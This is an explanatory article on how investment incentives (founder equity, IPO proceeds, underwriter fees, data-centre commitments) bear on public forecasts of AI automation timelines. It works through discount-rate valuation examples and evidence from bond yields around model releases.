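# How investment incentives shape public claims about the pace of AI automation

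## Public claims about how fast AI will automate work, and who profits from them

A timeline claim is a public statement of when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a certain ability or have a certain effect, such as writing software as well as a trained engineer or putting a tenth of the workforce out of a job. Many of the best-known timeline claims come from people who run, fund or supply AI companies. These people usually have shares, options, fees or funding whose value depends on what investors believe about AI. People inside and outside the industry disagree about whether these financial interests affect the predictions.

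Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable AI models), made one of the most widely repeated claims. In an interview published on 28 May 2025, he warned that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) also quotes him on a possible future in which the economy grows by 10% a year "and 20% of people don't have jobs". He repeated the forecast with a milder verb in a January 2026 essay, writing that AI "will disrupt 50% of entry-level white-collar jobs over 1–5 years" (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026).

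In February 2026, Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, predicted a much shorter timeline. He told the Financial Times that he expected "human-level performance on most, if not all, professional tasks". According to The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO*, he added that AI would fully automate most of what lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketers do at a computer "within the next 12 to 18 months", which means by August 2027 at the latest.

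In October 2023, Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, said that within a decade AI would be able to "do 80% of 80% of all jobs that we know of today", as Axios reported in *AI's hype balloon fills with investor helium*. By July 2025, he had shortened that forecast to five years in an interview with Fortune (2025).

### Capability, adoption and displacement

In these claims, "automation" can mean capability (what AI can do), adoption (how much organisations use it) or displacement (how many jobs it removes).

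AI capability, adoption and job displacement can be far apart, as in tax preparation. AI has the capability once it can complete a return as accurately as an accountant. Adoption happens when accounting firms hand returns over to it, and before that they have to buy the software, work out how to catch its mistakes and decide who is responsible to the tax authority for any they miss. Displacement happens only if the firms then employ fewer accountants. A firm that halves the cost of a return might instead take on clients who used to fill in their own forms.

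Amodei separates AI's capability from its effects on jobs. In the January essay he expects AI "more capable than everyone" within one to two years, but gives the disruption of jobs up to five. Fortune (2026) attributed the gap to his view that human-level AI will take a while to spread through society, which is also why he expects it to displace only half of entry-level knowledge workers. His forecast is less clear about displacement, since a disrupted job can change a great deal and still exist, whereas Axios used the phrase "wipe out" in 2025 and Fortune wrote in 2026 of jobs that AI would eliminate.

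Suleyman's forecast covers capability and then adoption, and the passage The Decoder quotes doesn't mention job losses. *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months* (Angelo, 2026) still presented the 18 months as the time left before law and business graduates are out of luck. Satya Nadella, Suleyman's boss at Microsoft, accepts that AI might automate existing tasks but expects new and more demanding ones to replace them.

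In the July 2025 interview, Khosla said both that AI would be able to do 80% of any job and that "80% of all jobs can be done by an AI". The first forecast leaves a fifth of the work in every job to a person, while the second leaves no work for people in four out of five jobs. In early March 2026, *OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla predicts today's 5-year-olds won't ever need to get* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported him as saying that AI would be capable of performing 80% of all jobs. Later that month, the headline of *Billionaire OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla thinks 80% of jobs could vanish* (Munis, 2026) changed the claim from capability to displacement. Khosla has also predicted displacement outright, telling Fortune in 2025 that by 2040 "the need to work will go away".

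In July 2026, Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, published a review of 18 months of the company's research. No occupation in the US Labor Department's catalogue had all of its tasks handled by Anthropic's model, Claude. Unemployment had not risen faster among workers whose tasks Claude often automates than among others, and the national rate stood at 4.2% in June. McCrory did find that employers had slowed their hiring of young people in the most exposed occupations. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar*, compared these findings with Amodei's warnings and found a sharp tension between them. The tension is real, but the review cannot settle Amodei's forecast because it came only fourteen months into a window of up to five years. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*,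 had already reported in May that Amodei had changed his tone on jobs.

### How expectations turn into money

When an AI company raises money in a private funding round, it sells new shares to a small group of investors at a negotiated price. That price multiplied by the total number of shares gives the company's valuation, which is what investors think the whole company is worth based on the profits they expect later. OpenAI raised $110 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $840 billion, from backers including SoftBank, Amazon and the chip maker Nvidia, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI will not go public in 2026*. By the autumn it was seeking at least $30 billion more at a valuation of around $1.4 trillion, according to Mint's *Sam Altman Reveals Why OpenAI Is Staying Private*. A new round at a higher share price makes every existing shareholder richer on paper.

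In an initial public offering (IPO), a company sells shares to the general public. It must first file a prospectus describing its business and risks with the market regulator. In the United States, this is Form S-1, filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The shares then trade on an exchange, and the company's valuation changes daily. Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026, selling 980 million shares at $83 each. OpenAI filed confidentially in June, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing in 2026, citing safety.

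Capital spending is what companies spend on long-lived assets, here mainly data centres and AI chips. A data centre costs billions of dollars before it earns any revenue, so the decision to build one depends on a forecast of how much computing customers will want, and when.

### Who speaks, and what they stand to gain

Founders have the most visible stakes. Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders holds about 1.3% of the company, and each had a fortune of about $24 billion when the shares closed at $97.17 on their first day, according to Sloan in *Anthropic founders' combined wealth jumps to $166 bn after record IPO*. CBS News' *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are worth about $20 billion each* puts Amodei's holding at 237.3 million shares, so each $1 change in the share price changes its value by about $237 million. The founders each sold about $280 million of shares in the offering, but a lock-up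 bars them from selling the rest for up to a year, so the amount they can cash in depends more on the price in 2027 than on first-day excitement. They have also pledged to give 80% of their equity to philanthropy, but the pledges are revocable, and founders who plan to give away a fortune may still want it to be large.

Staff have stakes too, mostly in stock options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. Eastern Eye's *Anthropic's $1.5tn IPO puts seven co-founders on path to $20bn fortunes each* reports, citing the prospectus, that at the end of September 2026 Anthropic's employees had $119 billion of paper gains on options with an average purchase price of $2.91 a share. They could already exercise options accounting for about $73 billion of that. These stakes matter because researchers and engineers also talk in public about how fast AI is moving, and few readers will know what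 they own.

Financial incentives are less clear-cut among OpenAI's leaders. Greg Brockman, a co-founder, has a stake that was worth nearly $30 billion earlier in 2026. Sam Altman has no direct equity and a reported salary of about $76,000, according to NDTV Profit's *$30 Billion Mistake?*, and he now says he should have taken shares. In October, Dina (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price* that Altman had told Vanity Fair that if the share price drops, "then it falls". He has other investments, including Helion, a fusion-power company that could gain if data centres need more electricity. Chang (2026), in *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks*, expected the filing to bring closer scrutiny of those investments. Altman also makes claims about AI timelines. In February 2025 he wrote that systems pointing towards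 human-level AI were "coming into view".

Venture investors such as Khosla buy shares in young companies, generally with other people's money, and keep part of the gain, which can be very large. The data firm PitchBook valued Anthropic at $461 million in its first funding round in 2021, and the offer price in November 2026 implied a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Axios observed in 2023 that the most inflated predictions were coming from investors, not from the people building the systems.

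Chip makers are the first in the AI supply chain to profit, because they make their money when a lab or cloud company orders chips. They keep the payment even if the automation that justified the order arrives years late. Nvidia also stands to profit as a shareholder in OpenAI.

Hyperscalers are companies that run very large cloud data centres, such as Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. They rent computing power to AI labs and sell their own AI products, such as Microsoft's Copilot. Anthropic's expenses for the first half of 2026 included almost $9 billion for computing and infrastructure, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*, and such spending is revenue for the companies that own the machines. Several hyperscalers also own stakes in the labs. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO*, counts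 both Amazon and Google among the listing's winners. Before the listing, in the first quarter of 2026, Amazon booked $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on Anthropic. Fortune (2026) traced $12.3 billion of that to an upward revaluation after a private funding round, so other investors' optimism about Anthropic directly increased Amazon's reported profit.

Banks can profit from a prediction about AI without making one themselves. The 22 banks that sold Anthropic's shares stood to collect about $550 million, or 0.68% of the money raised, according to Valle and Wang in *Wall Street banks set for banner year*. At that rate, each extra dollar on the offer price would bring them nearly $7 million. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, which led the sale, were due more than $110 million each. Fees on smaller listings run as high as 7%, but banks accept the lower rate partly because trading, lending and wealth-management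 business tends to follow.

Companies that buy AI have a different stake, since they can tell shareholders that it will cut their costs. Executives who own stock gain if investors see layoffs as a sign of efficiency rather than weakness. Jim Farley, the chief executive of Ford, predicted in 2025 that AI would halve the number of white-collar jobs in the United States. The security company CrowdStrike cut 500 jobs that May, 5% of its staff, and cited "AI reshaping every industry".

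### Four explanations

Suppose that people with stakes in AI do predict faster automation than people without them. There are at least four possible reasons, and more than one can be true of the same person:

1. Strategic exaggeration: they say that automation will come sooner than they believe it will.
2. Motivated belief: they sincerely believe what they say, but the belief has bent towards what pays.
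3. The selection effect: people who already expected fast progress are the ones who found, join and fund AI companies.
4. Better information: they see unreleased models, internal test results and customers' orders, so they know things that outsiders do not.

Researchers and executives have disagreed for some time about why AI companies predict rapid progress. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, suspects the claims are strategic because companies "made these big investments, and they have to pay off". Barfield (2025), in *Startups and academics clash over whether superhuman AI is really 'coming into*, also reports the view of Sean O hEigeartaigh at Cambridge, who thinks that people optimistic about current techniques are more likely to work at the companies. Amodei told Big Technology that he speaks more forcefully because powerful systems are getting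 closer, and he asks critics who accuse him of hype to consider what happens if the warnings are right. He has also argued that the trillions of dollars to be made from AI tempt its leaders to play down the dangers, which would push their public statements away from hype.

A speaker's financial stake in a claim weakens their word as evidence, because we would expect to hear much the same thing from an honest insider with good information and a dishonest one with shares to sell. The claim may still be true: chip makers have an obvious interest in forecasting a boom in demand for chips, and sometimes there is a boom. Telling the honest insider from the dishonest one requires other evidence, such as what the same person says when a false statement could bring a lawsuit, or how accurate their earlier predicted dates were.

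## How an expected automation date enters a company's valuation

A shareholder in an AI company gains from a prediction of early automation only if the expected date affects the share price. The date matters a lot for a company that expects most of its profits in the future, because investors discount later profits more heavily.

Investors pay less today for money that arrives later, because they could invest elsewhere in the meantime and because a profit expected in ten years may never arrive. The yearly return they demand for waiting and bearing that risk is the discount rate, written r. At a rate of 10%, $110 due in one year is worth $100 today, and so is $121 due in two years. A payment due in T years is worth its face amount divided by (1 + r)^T today.

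### What a delay costs

Imagine an AI lab that will earn a profit of X dollars a year, for ever, once AI can do most office work. If the profits began next year, the lab would be worth X/r, because a sum of X/r invested at the rate r produces X every year without shrinking. If the profits begin only after T years of waiting, investors must discount that sum by T years:

Value of the profits = (X/r) / (1 + r)^T

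Until then the lab loses L dollars a year. Losses that went on for ever would cost L/r in today's money. These stop after T years, so the later ones drop out:

Value of the losses = (L/r) × [1 − 1/(1 + r)^T]

The lab has to cover its losses by borrowing or by selling new shares, so the existing shareholders bear them, and the company is worth the profits less the losses. Suppose that X is $200 billion, L is $50 billion and r is 10%. To the nearest billion, the values are:

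| Years until profits start (T) | Profits, in today's money | Losses until then, in today's money | Value of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $1,503bn | $124bn | $1,378bn |
| 6 | $1,129bn | $218bn | $911bn |
| 10 | $771bn | $307bn | $464bn |

The lab is worth three times as much when profits are three years away as when they are ten years away, even though the eventual product and yearly profit are the same. Each extra year of waiting reduces the value of the profits by 9% and adds a year of losses. If the wait lasts about 17 years, the losses cancel out the value of the profits and the lab is worth nothing.

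The same arithmetic can be used to estimate roughly what profits would justify Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation at its listing. At the same 10% rate, and ignoring whatever Anthropic earns or loses in the meantime, it would need profits of about $200 billion a year if they start after three years, $266 billion if they start after six, and $389 billion if they start after ten. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026, before any costs, was $33.2 billion, according to Cabot Wealth's *Anthropic's S-1*. An investor who thinks automation will take ten years rather than three therefore has to expect much larger annual profits or pay less for the shares.

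Nobody knows T, so investors in effect give each possible date a probability, p, and average the values:

V = p₁ × V(T₁) + p₂ × V(T₂) + p₃ × V(T₃) + …

If investors give the hypothetical lab a 25% chance of profits after three years, 50% after six and 25% after ten, it is worth $916 billion. The average wait is 6.25 years, but a lab certain to wait that long would be worth only $878 billion. Uncertainty about the date adds value here because, compared with profits after six years, profits after three add $467 billion and profits after ten subtract $447 billion. Investors should also allow for the chance that the profits never come. If they put that chance at 20%, and expect the lab in that case to close after ten years of losses, the value falls to $671 billion.

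A timeline claim can therefore move the price without convincing anyone that automation is imminent. If a chief executive's interview persuades investors to shift ten percentage points of probability from the ten-year date to the three-year date, the lab's valuation rises by $91 billion. Investors who remember that the executive owns shares may shift their estimates much less, or not at all.

### The $28.5 trillion and $40 trillion markets

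Investors also need a figure for X. Companies give them a starting point in the total addressable market, the revenue a company would have if it won every customer it could serve. Investors can multiply that figure by the market share the company might win and the profit margin it might earn. A $40 trillion market, a 2.5% share and a 20% profit margin give $200 billion a year, the invented lab's X.

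Some companies measure their market conservatively. The data company Snowflake counted its potential customers and estimated what each could spend, according to Hindustan Times' *See How Anthropic Arrived at Its Mind-Boggling $40 Trillion Market Opportunity*. Others measure the activity around their product. Airbnb claimed a $3.4 trillion market in 2020 by adding up short stays, long stays and holiday experiences. Uber claimed $6 trillion in 2019 by valuing the miles people travel worldwide by private car and public transport. Wall Street considered Uber's figure aggressive at the time, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is expected to pitch investors a $30tn market opportunity*.

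SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, bought xAI, the lab that makes the Grok chatbot, in February 2026 and listed its shares in June. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) puts its total addressable market at $28.5 trillion, slightly less than the yearly output of the United States, as Axios noted in *SpaceX's galaxy math* (2026). AI accounts for $26.5 trillion of it: $22.7 trillion for business applications, $2.4 trillion for computing infrastructure, $760 billion for consumer subscriptions and $600 billion for digital advertising. The rest is $1.6 trillion for satellite internet and phone service and $370 billion for rockets and other space services. SpaceX's AI division had revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025 and an operating loss of $6.4 billion. Cape Fear Advisors, in *SpaceX's $28,500,000,000,000 TAM*, put the total addressable market at about 1,500 times the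 whole company's annual revenue.

SpaceX built the total from industry publications, its own research and its managers' assumptions, and it excluded China and Russia. Nearly 80% of the total comes from business applications, a line roughly 30 times the size of today's entire business software market, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Targets a Valuation Higher Than Meta and Berkshire Combined*. Businesses would presumably have to find most of that money outside their software budgets, most obviously in wages. Yet SpaceX writes in the filing that it sees AI "not as a substitute for human minds" but as an amplifier of them.

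Anthropic counted labour directly in its $30 trillion market figure, which was meant to cover the work that AI models could complete, according to people familiar with the plans who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. In August 2026, Fortune's *Anthropic wants investors to believe its market is worth $30 trillion* quoted Alex Brunicki, a partner at the venture firm Backed VC, on the logic. Ordinary software helps a worker and competes for a software budget, but if Claude writes the code from start to finish, Brunicki argued, its market is "essentially the labor market for that work output".

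When Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October, the number had grown by a third and seemed to have a broader basis. The company estimated that all the work of the world's knowledge workers was worth more than $40 trillion in 2025, but did not say how much of that work AI could do. The figure is about a third of the world's gross domestic product, which Mint puts at $118 trillion. Anthropic did not call it a "total addressable market", but Hindustan Times and others treated it as one. Using a market of $30 trillion instead of $40 trillion, with the same 2.5% share and 20% margin, lowers X from $200 billion to $150 billion. With a six-year wait, that change alone cuts the hypothetical lab's value by $282 billion.

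The prospectus describes the near-term opportunity as making knowledge workers "meaningfully more productive", which is worth less to customers than replacing them. If an accountant who costs a firm $80,000 a year becomes 25% more productive with AI, the firm gains about $20,000 of extra work and has no reason to pay more than that for the software. If AI replaces the accountant, the firm could pay up to $80,000, provided no rival lab offers the same thing for less. The $40 trillion is therefore a ceiling on what customers might pay if AI replaces knowledge workers entirely, and it is far too high if AI mostly helps them. Cabot Wealth, which publishes investment advice, reviewed the prospectus's customer case studies and found impressive results in software, cybersecurity and the life sciences but poor ones in other industries.

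Anthropic's figure also leaves out manual work, and neither company's total accounts for the cost of serving the market. SpaceX, which is legally liable for its prospectus, warns readers there against relying too heavily on its market estimates. Most important for valuation, an addressable market estimate does not include a date. An investor who uses the prospectus's $40 trillion figure still needs an estimate of T, and executives' public predictions are one of the few sources for it.

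### Who supplies the growth figures

Companies often back their own estimates with outside ones. Anthropic cited IDC, a market research firm, which expects AI spending to have a cumulative effect of $22.5 trillion on the world economy by 2031. Anthropic said it thought the effect could be greater. The figure covers several years and includes all the economic activity that IDC attributes to AI, most of which would never reach an AI company as revenue, so it is not a market size. If IDC started counting in 2026, its estimate averages less than $4 trillion a year, about a tenth of the $40 trillion.

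SpaceX lists 41 outside sources for its industry data and says it commissioned none of them. They include public bodies such as NASA and the International Energy Agency, and consultancies such as McKinsey, whose report on the "$7 trillion race" to build data centres matches the investment figure SpaceX uses. Some sources have a direct commercial interest. SpaceX plans to put data centres in orbit from 2028, and its source on that business is an article by the chief executive of Starcloud, a start-up that wants to build them. The mobile industry's lobby group, the Cellular Telecommunications and Internet Association, forecast that more radio spectrum could add $1.4 trillion to economic growth. McKinsey and IDC have a weaker interest, because they sell advice and research to companies that want to enter growing markets.

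Outside estimates can also be too low. IBTimes UK compares SpaceX's $2.4 trillion estimate for AI infrastructure with independent estimates of about $101 billion for the global market in 2026, rising to perhaps $202 billion by 2031. The independent estimates must use a narrow definition of the market, because Anthropic alone has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power, or $15 billion a year. A company can therefore choose among estimates of the same market that differ by a factor of more than 20.

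Banks have a direct interest in the companies they write about. The cover of SpaceX's prospectus lists 23 underwriters, the banks that sell the shares. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley head the list, as they do on Anthropic's prospectus. Underwriters also employ analysts, who usually start publishing profit forecasts and recommendations on the new shares a few weeks after the listing.

*Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (Michaely and Womack, 1999) is the classic study of whether underwriters' analysts favour their employer's clients. It covers companies that went public in the United States in 1990 and 1991, and compares "buy" recommendations from the lead underwriter's analysts with those from analysts at unconnected firms. The underwriters' analysts issued about 50% more of them. The shares they recommended had done worse before the recommendation,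 rose less when it came out and did worse afterwards. Michaely and Womack concluded that the recommendations were biased and that investors only partly allowed for the bias. If the underwriters' analysts had recommended these shares because they knew the companies better, their picks should have done better than the others.

That evidence is old, and the rules have changed since. In 2003, ten large banks, including Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, settled with US regulators for about $1.4 billion and had to separate their analysts from their deal-makers. But the fees are still large, and forecasts for AI companies leave more room for optimism than most because so much of the value depends on profits that nobody can check for years. IBTimes UK reported that one research firm valued SpaceX at $780 billion, less than half the $1.75 trillion the company sought, partly because it doubted the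 AI assumptions.

### Why an earlier date may not help shareholders

We assume that the invented lab earns $200 billion a year whether automation arrives in three years or ten, but a shareholder has several reasons to doubt this. Bringing the date forward from six years to three raises the lab's value from $911 billion to $1,378 billion, but the gain disappears if the yearly profit is $138 billion.

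If several labs can automate accounting at about the same time, customers can use the competition to push prices down. A shareholder in one lab mainly needs that lab to get there before its rivals, and can't learn which lab will win from a public claim that AI will automate office work by 2028. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's core plan as using AI to speed up the development of better AI, and finds a warning in the prospectus that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. So early progress would help that plan if Anthropic made it, but hurt it if OpenAI did.

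A related problem is that the $40 trillion figure values knowledge work at current prices. If AI does for $10 what an accountant does for $100, customers must buy ten times as much accounting to keep the market the same size in dollars. SpaceX writes in its prospectus that the long-term economics of AI companies will depend on who can supply computing at the lowest cost per token, the unit of text that models process. If AI companies compete this way, much of the benefit of cheaper accounting would go to the people who buy it.

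Governments might also take a larger share of AI companies' profits. If unemployment rose as far as Amodei has warned, they would collect less tax on wages and spend more on people out of work, and those profits would be an obvious thing to tax. Many customers would also have less to spend in that case.

Higher interest rates could cancel the gain even if profits held up. If early automation raised the lab's discount rate from 10% to a little over 13%, its value with a three-year wait would fall back to $911 billion. Several smaller changes could together cancel it too. Suppose competition cuts profit by 15%, new taxes take 10% of what remains, and the discount rate rises by one percentage point. The lab that reaches automation in three years is then worth $895 billion, less than it would have been worth with a six-year wait and none of those changes.

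An early automation date greatly benefits a company with fixed bills, because the company needs revenue in time to pay them, even if its profits are thin. Anthropic, for example, has $895 billion of spending commitments through 2045, nearly $450 billion of which is due by the end of 2030.

### Whether investors expect rapid automation

In theory, interest rates should rise if people come to believe in rapid automation. Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has less reason to save today and more reason to borrow, so lenders can charge more. Fear of a catastrophe also raises rates, since people who doubt they will be alive have little reason to save. *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2026) makes this argument and supports it with data from many countries, where interest rates after inflation tend to be higher when people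 expect faster growth. Uncertainty pushes rates down, because worried people save more.

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, tested the idea on US government bonds. A bond's yield is the yearly return a buyer locks in, and it falls when investors bid up the price. The July 2026 version of the paper measures how yields moved in the weeks around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Most of the fall came in the two or three weeks before a release, perhaps because outside testers often get early access.

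To see whether chance could explain this, Andrews and Farboodi drew random dates from the same years 5,000 times and repeated the calculation. With a window of 15 trading days on each side of the release, random dates produced a change as large as the real one about 4% of the time, after a correction for the number of bonds tested. With 30 days on each side, they did so 13% of the time, which economists would normally call insignificant. A second test, which drops the assumption that release dates are random, gave weaker results in both windows.

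The pattern is clearer when the releases are split by whether the crowd's date for general AI on Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events, moved closer or further away. Yields fell significantly around the 17 releases where the date moved closer, and moved little around the 13 where it moved further away. The result holds when any single release is removed, but removing certain pairs or trios makes it statistically insignificant.

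Good news about AI has come with lower interest rates, the opposite of what the simple theory predicts for a coming boom. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that, if the theory were right, each release would have lowered either investors' expectations of yearly consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme event, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, expected growth would have fallen by about 1.5 points, and they regard the size of that fall as a reason to look for other explanations. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, took an earlier version of their paper as evidence that markets don't.

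Other economists think that yields could fall even if investors expect a boom. In a model by Maresca (2026), the gains from AI go to shareholders, while the households that buy safe bonds expect AI to hurt their wages and so save more. Caballero (2026) suggests that AI makes wealthy people wealthier, and that they bid up bond prices because they save much of their gains. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, question whether falling yields mean lower growth expectations. They propose that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. Andrews and Farboodi found little support for that idea, since the price of insurance against a US default showed no strong pattern around the releases. They cannot decide between the remaining explanations with bond data alone. In their view, investors at least take the possibility of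 transformative AI seriously, because otherwise a new chatbot would not affect government bonds.

Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, replicated the fall in yields for closed models, whose weights companies keep private, but found the opposite for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Yields rose by roughly 0.1 percentage points around a typical open release. Across both kinds together, the cumulative effect was hard to distinguish from zero. Perhaps investors expect closed models to enrich their owners and open ones to spread the gains more widely, which would fit Maresca's model. The result is also a reason not to read too much into one list of release dates.

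This evidence weakens the worry that higher interest rates will cancel the benefit of early automation to AI companies' valuations. Lowering the discount rate from 10% to 9.9% would add about $17 billion to the value of the invented lab with a six-year wait. PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?* also argues that AI may hold rates down for some years even if it raises growth later. PIMCO has a stake in that view because it manages bond funds, which gain when yields fall. Share prices give less support to the idea that faster AI is good for shareholders. Andrews and Farboodi found that around AI releases, even those that shortened forecasts, both the S&P 500 index of large US companies and Nvidia's shares mostly moved as they did around random dates. Nvidia's price rose a great deal over those years, but the releases explain little of the rise.

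Wachter and Wachter (2026) come closer to finding that people with money at stake expect a boom. They estimate how fast the economy would have to grow to justify what the big technology companies are spending on AI, and find that growth would have to be very fast, with wide uncertainty around the estimate. Their calculation also relies on the industry's own forecasts, so if those are too optimistic, the growth estimate will be too high.

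## Why data-centre and chip spending needs demand to arrive early

Companies that buy chips and build data centres need customers soon, because chips lose most of their value within a few years whether or not anyone uses them. A lab that rents its computers by the month can wait longer for automation, as long as its shareholders will cover the losses. For companies that have bought their chips, a forecast of early automation gives investors a reason to expect customers soon.

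### Spending and commitments in 2026

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta put just over $210 billion into capital spending between July and September 2026, 84% more than in the same months of 2025. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) compiles most of the figures below from the companies' quarterly results. The last column shows free cash flow, the cash a business has left after its capital spending. Microsoft's figure in that column comes from CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears* and Meta's from Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026).

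| Company | Capital spending, July–September 2026 | Company's forecast for 2026 | Free cash flow, July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7bn | about $220bn | negative |
| Alphabet | $51.4bn | $195–205bn | –$9.1bn |
| Microsoft | $45.2bn | about $170bn | $18.6bn |
| Meta | $34.9bn | $135–145bn | –$2.1bn |
| Total | $210.2bn | $720–740bn | |

Some of this money has little to do with AI. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, accounts for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in spending, and the rest goes to its other businesses. But total spending is still rising fast, and Amazon and Alphabet have both told investors to expect much higher spending in 2027. Bank of America thinks the hyperscalers could spend up to $1,163 billion that year. According to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*, that would leave them about $163 billion short of cash.

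The companies have also signed contracts for later years. Alphabet's quarterly filing shows $924.4 billion of purchase commitments for things such as chips, servers, electricity and video rights, according to Rijo's *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (2026). Alphabet has also signed $130.5 billion of leases that have not started yet and guaranteed up to $98.5 billion of other companies' bills for data centres and power equipment. Its purchase commitments were $811 billion at the end of June, after growing by nearly $500 billion in three months, according to Investor.bg's *Ангажиментите на Alphabet за бъдещи разходи растат до 811 млрд. долара*. Meta has committed about $825 billion to future spending, according to Portfolio's *Óriási bejelentést tett a Meta* (2026).

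Anthropic had commitments of $895.4 billion at 30 September 2026, more than Meta, although its revenue is about a quarter of Meta's. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*, the largest are about $161 billion for equipment leases linked to the chip designer Broadcom, $121 billion for Google, up to $120.5 billion for SpaceX and $110 billion for Amazon. The total leaves out $125–150 billion that Anthropic plans to spend on Google's chips, because that deal has no fixed dollar amount. About $70 billion falls due within 12 months, roughly a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate of $17 billion a quarter.

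Adding the companies' commitments together would count some money more than once. Anthropic's payments to Google, for instance, help Google pay its own suppliers.

### Contracts that Anthropic must pay even if it doesn't use the capacity

Many of these contracts are "take-or-pay", meaning the customer owes a minimum amount even if it uses less. If a lab commits to buying $10 billion of computing a year but needs only $6 billion, it still pays the full $10 billion, or $1.67 for each dollar's worth it uses.

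An earlier draft of Anthropic's prospectus listed $518 billion of planned spending with six partners. About 80% of that could not be cancelled or had to be paid regardless of use, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. That share consisted of at least $111.1 billion owed to Google, $110 billion to Amazon, $31.4 billion to Microsoft and $161.2 billion on the Broadcom leases, a total of $413.7 billion. The prospectus says of the Google contract, which runs to July 2033: "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference." Most of the rest was a deal with SpaceX's xAI that Anthropic could largely cancel with 90 days' notice.

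Anthropic signs these contracts because running short of computing is also expensive. It usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, but third-quarter demand exceeded what it had booked, so it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at much higher prices. An AI lab therefore has to guess demand a year or more ahead, and guessing too high or too low costs it money.

Anthropic has booked computing capacity on the assumption that it will grow a lot. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimated that the company's five largest computing deals would cost about $103 billion a year on average once the suppliers deliver everything. That is more than twice Anthropic's yearly revenue at its second-quarter pace and about one and a half times its yearly revenue at its third-quarter pace. Anthropic warns investors that new hardware may arrive before the revenue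 meant to pay for it.

### What a two-year delay costs

Imagine that a company buys $700 billion of equipment, roughly what the four hyperscalers will spend in 2026. The equipment lasts five years and then has no value. The lenders and shareholders who paid for it want 10% a year. Discounting each year's income at that rate gives the amount that the equipment must earn every year, after electricity and other running costs, for the investors to break even:

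Required yearly income = 700 / (1/1.1 + 1/1.1² + 1/1.1³ + 1/1.1⁴ + 1/1.1⁵) = 700 / 3.791 = $185 billion

If customers arrive two years late, the equipment earns nothing in its first two years, and the first two terms drop out:

Required yearly income = 700 / (1/1.1³ + 1/1.1⁴ + 1/1.1⁵) = 700 / 2.055 = $341 billion

| Customers arrive | Years of income left | Required income per year |
|---|---|---|
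| On time | 5 | $185bn |
| One year late | 4 | $243bn |
| Two years late | 3 | $341bn |
| Three years late | 2 | $537bn |

A two-year delay in demand raises the required income by 84%. Most of the increase comes from having only three years to earn the money back, and the rest from the extra interest. The company can't avoid this by keeping the chips in a warehouse until customers want them, because by then its rivals will own newer chips that do the same work for less money and electricity.

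The outcome is less severe if customers arrive gradually. If they fill half the capacity for the first two years and all of it afterwards, the equipment must earn about $239 billion a year once it is full.

Five years is a slightly pessimistic guess for the equipment's life. Alphabet spreads the cost of its servers over six years, which would lower the required income to $161 billion on time and $267 billion after a two-year delay. Buildings last much longer. About 35% of Alphabet's infrastructure spending in the third quarter went on data centres, which it expects to use for between seven and 40 years. If 35% of the hypothetical $700 billion went on buildings that last 20 years, the required income would be $149 billion on time and $258 billion after two years. Microsoft would benefit less from this, since about three-quarters of its spending in the quarter went on short-lived assets, mainly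 processors, as 陆 (2026) reported in *微软最新财报出炉*. Even with these changes, a two-year delay still raises what the equipment must earn each year by roughly two-thirds or more.

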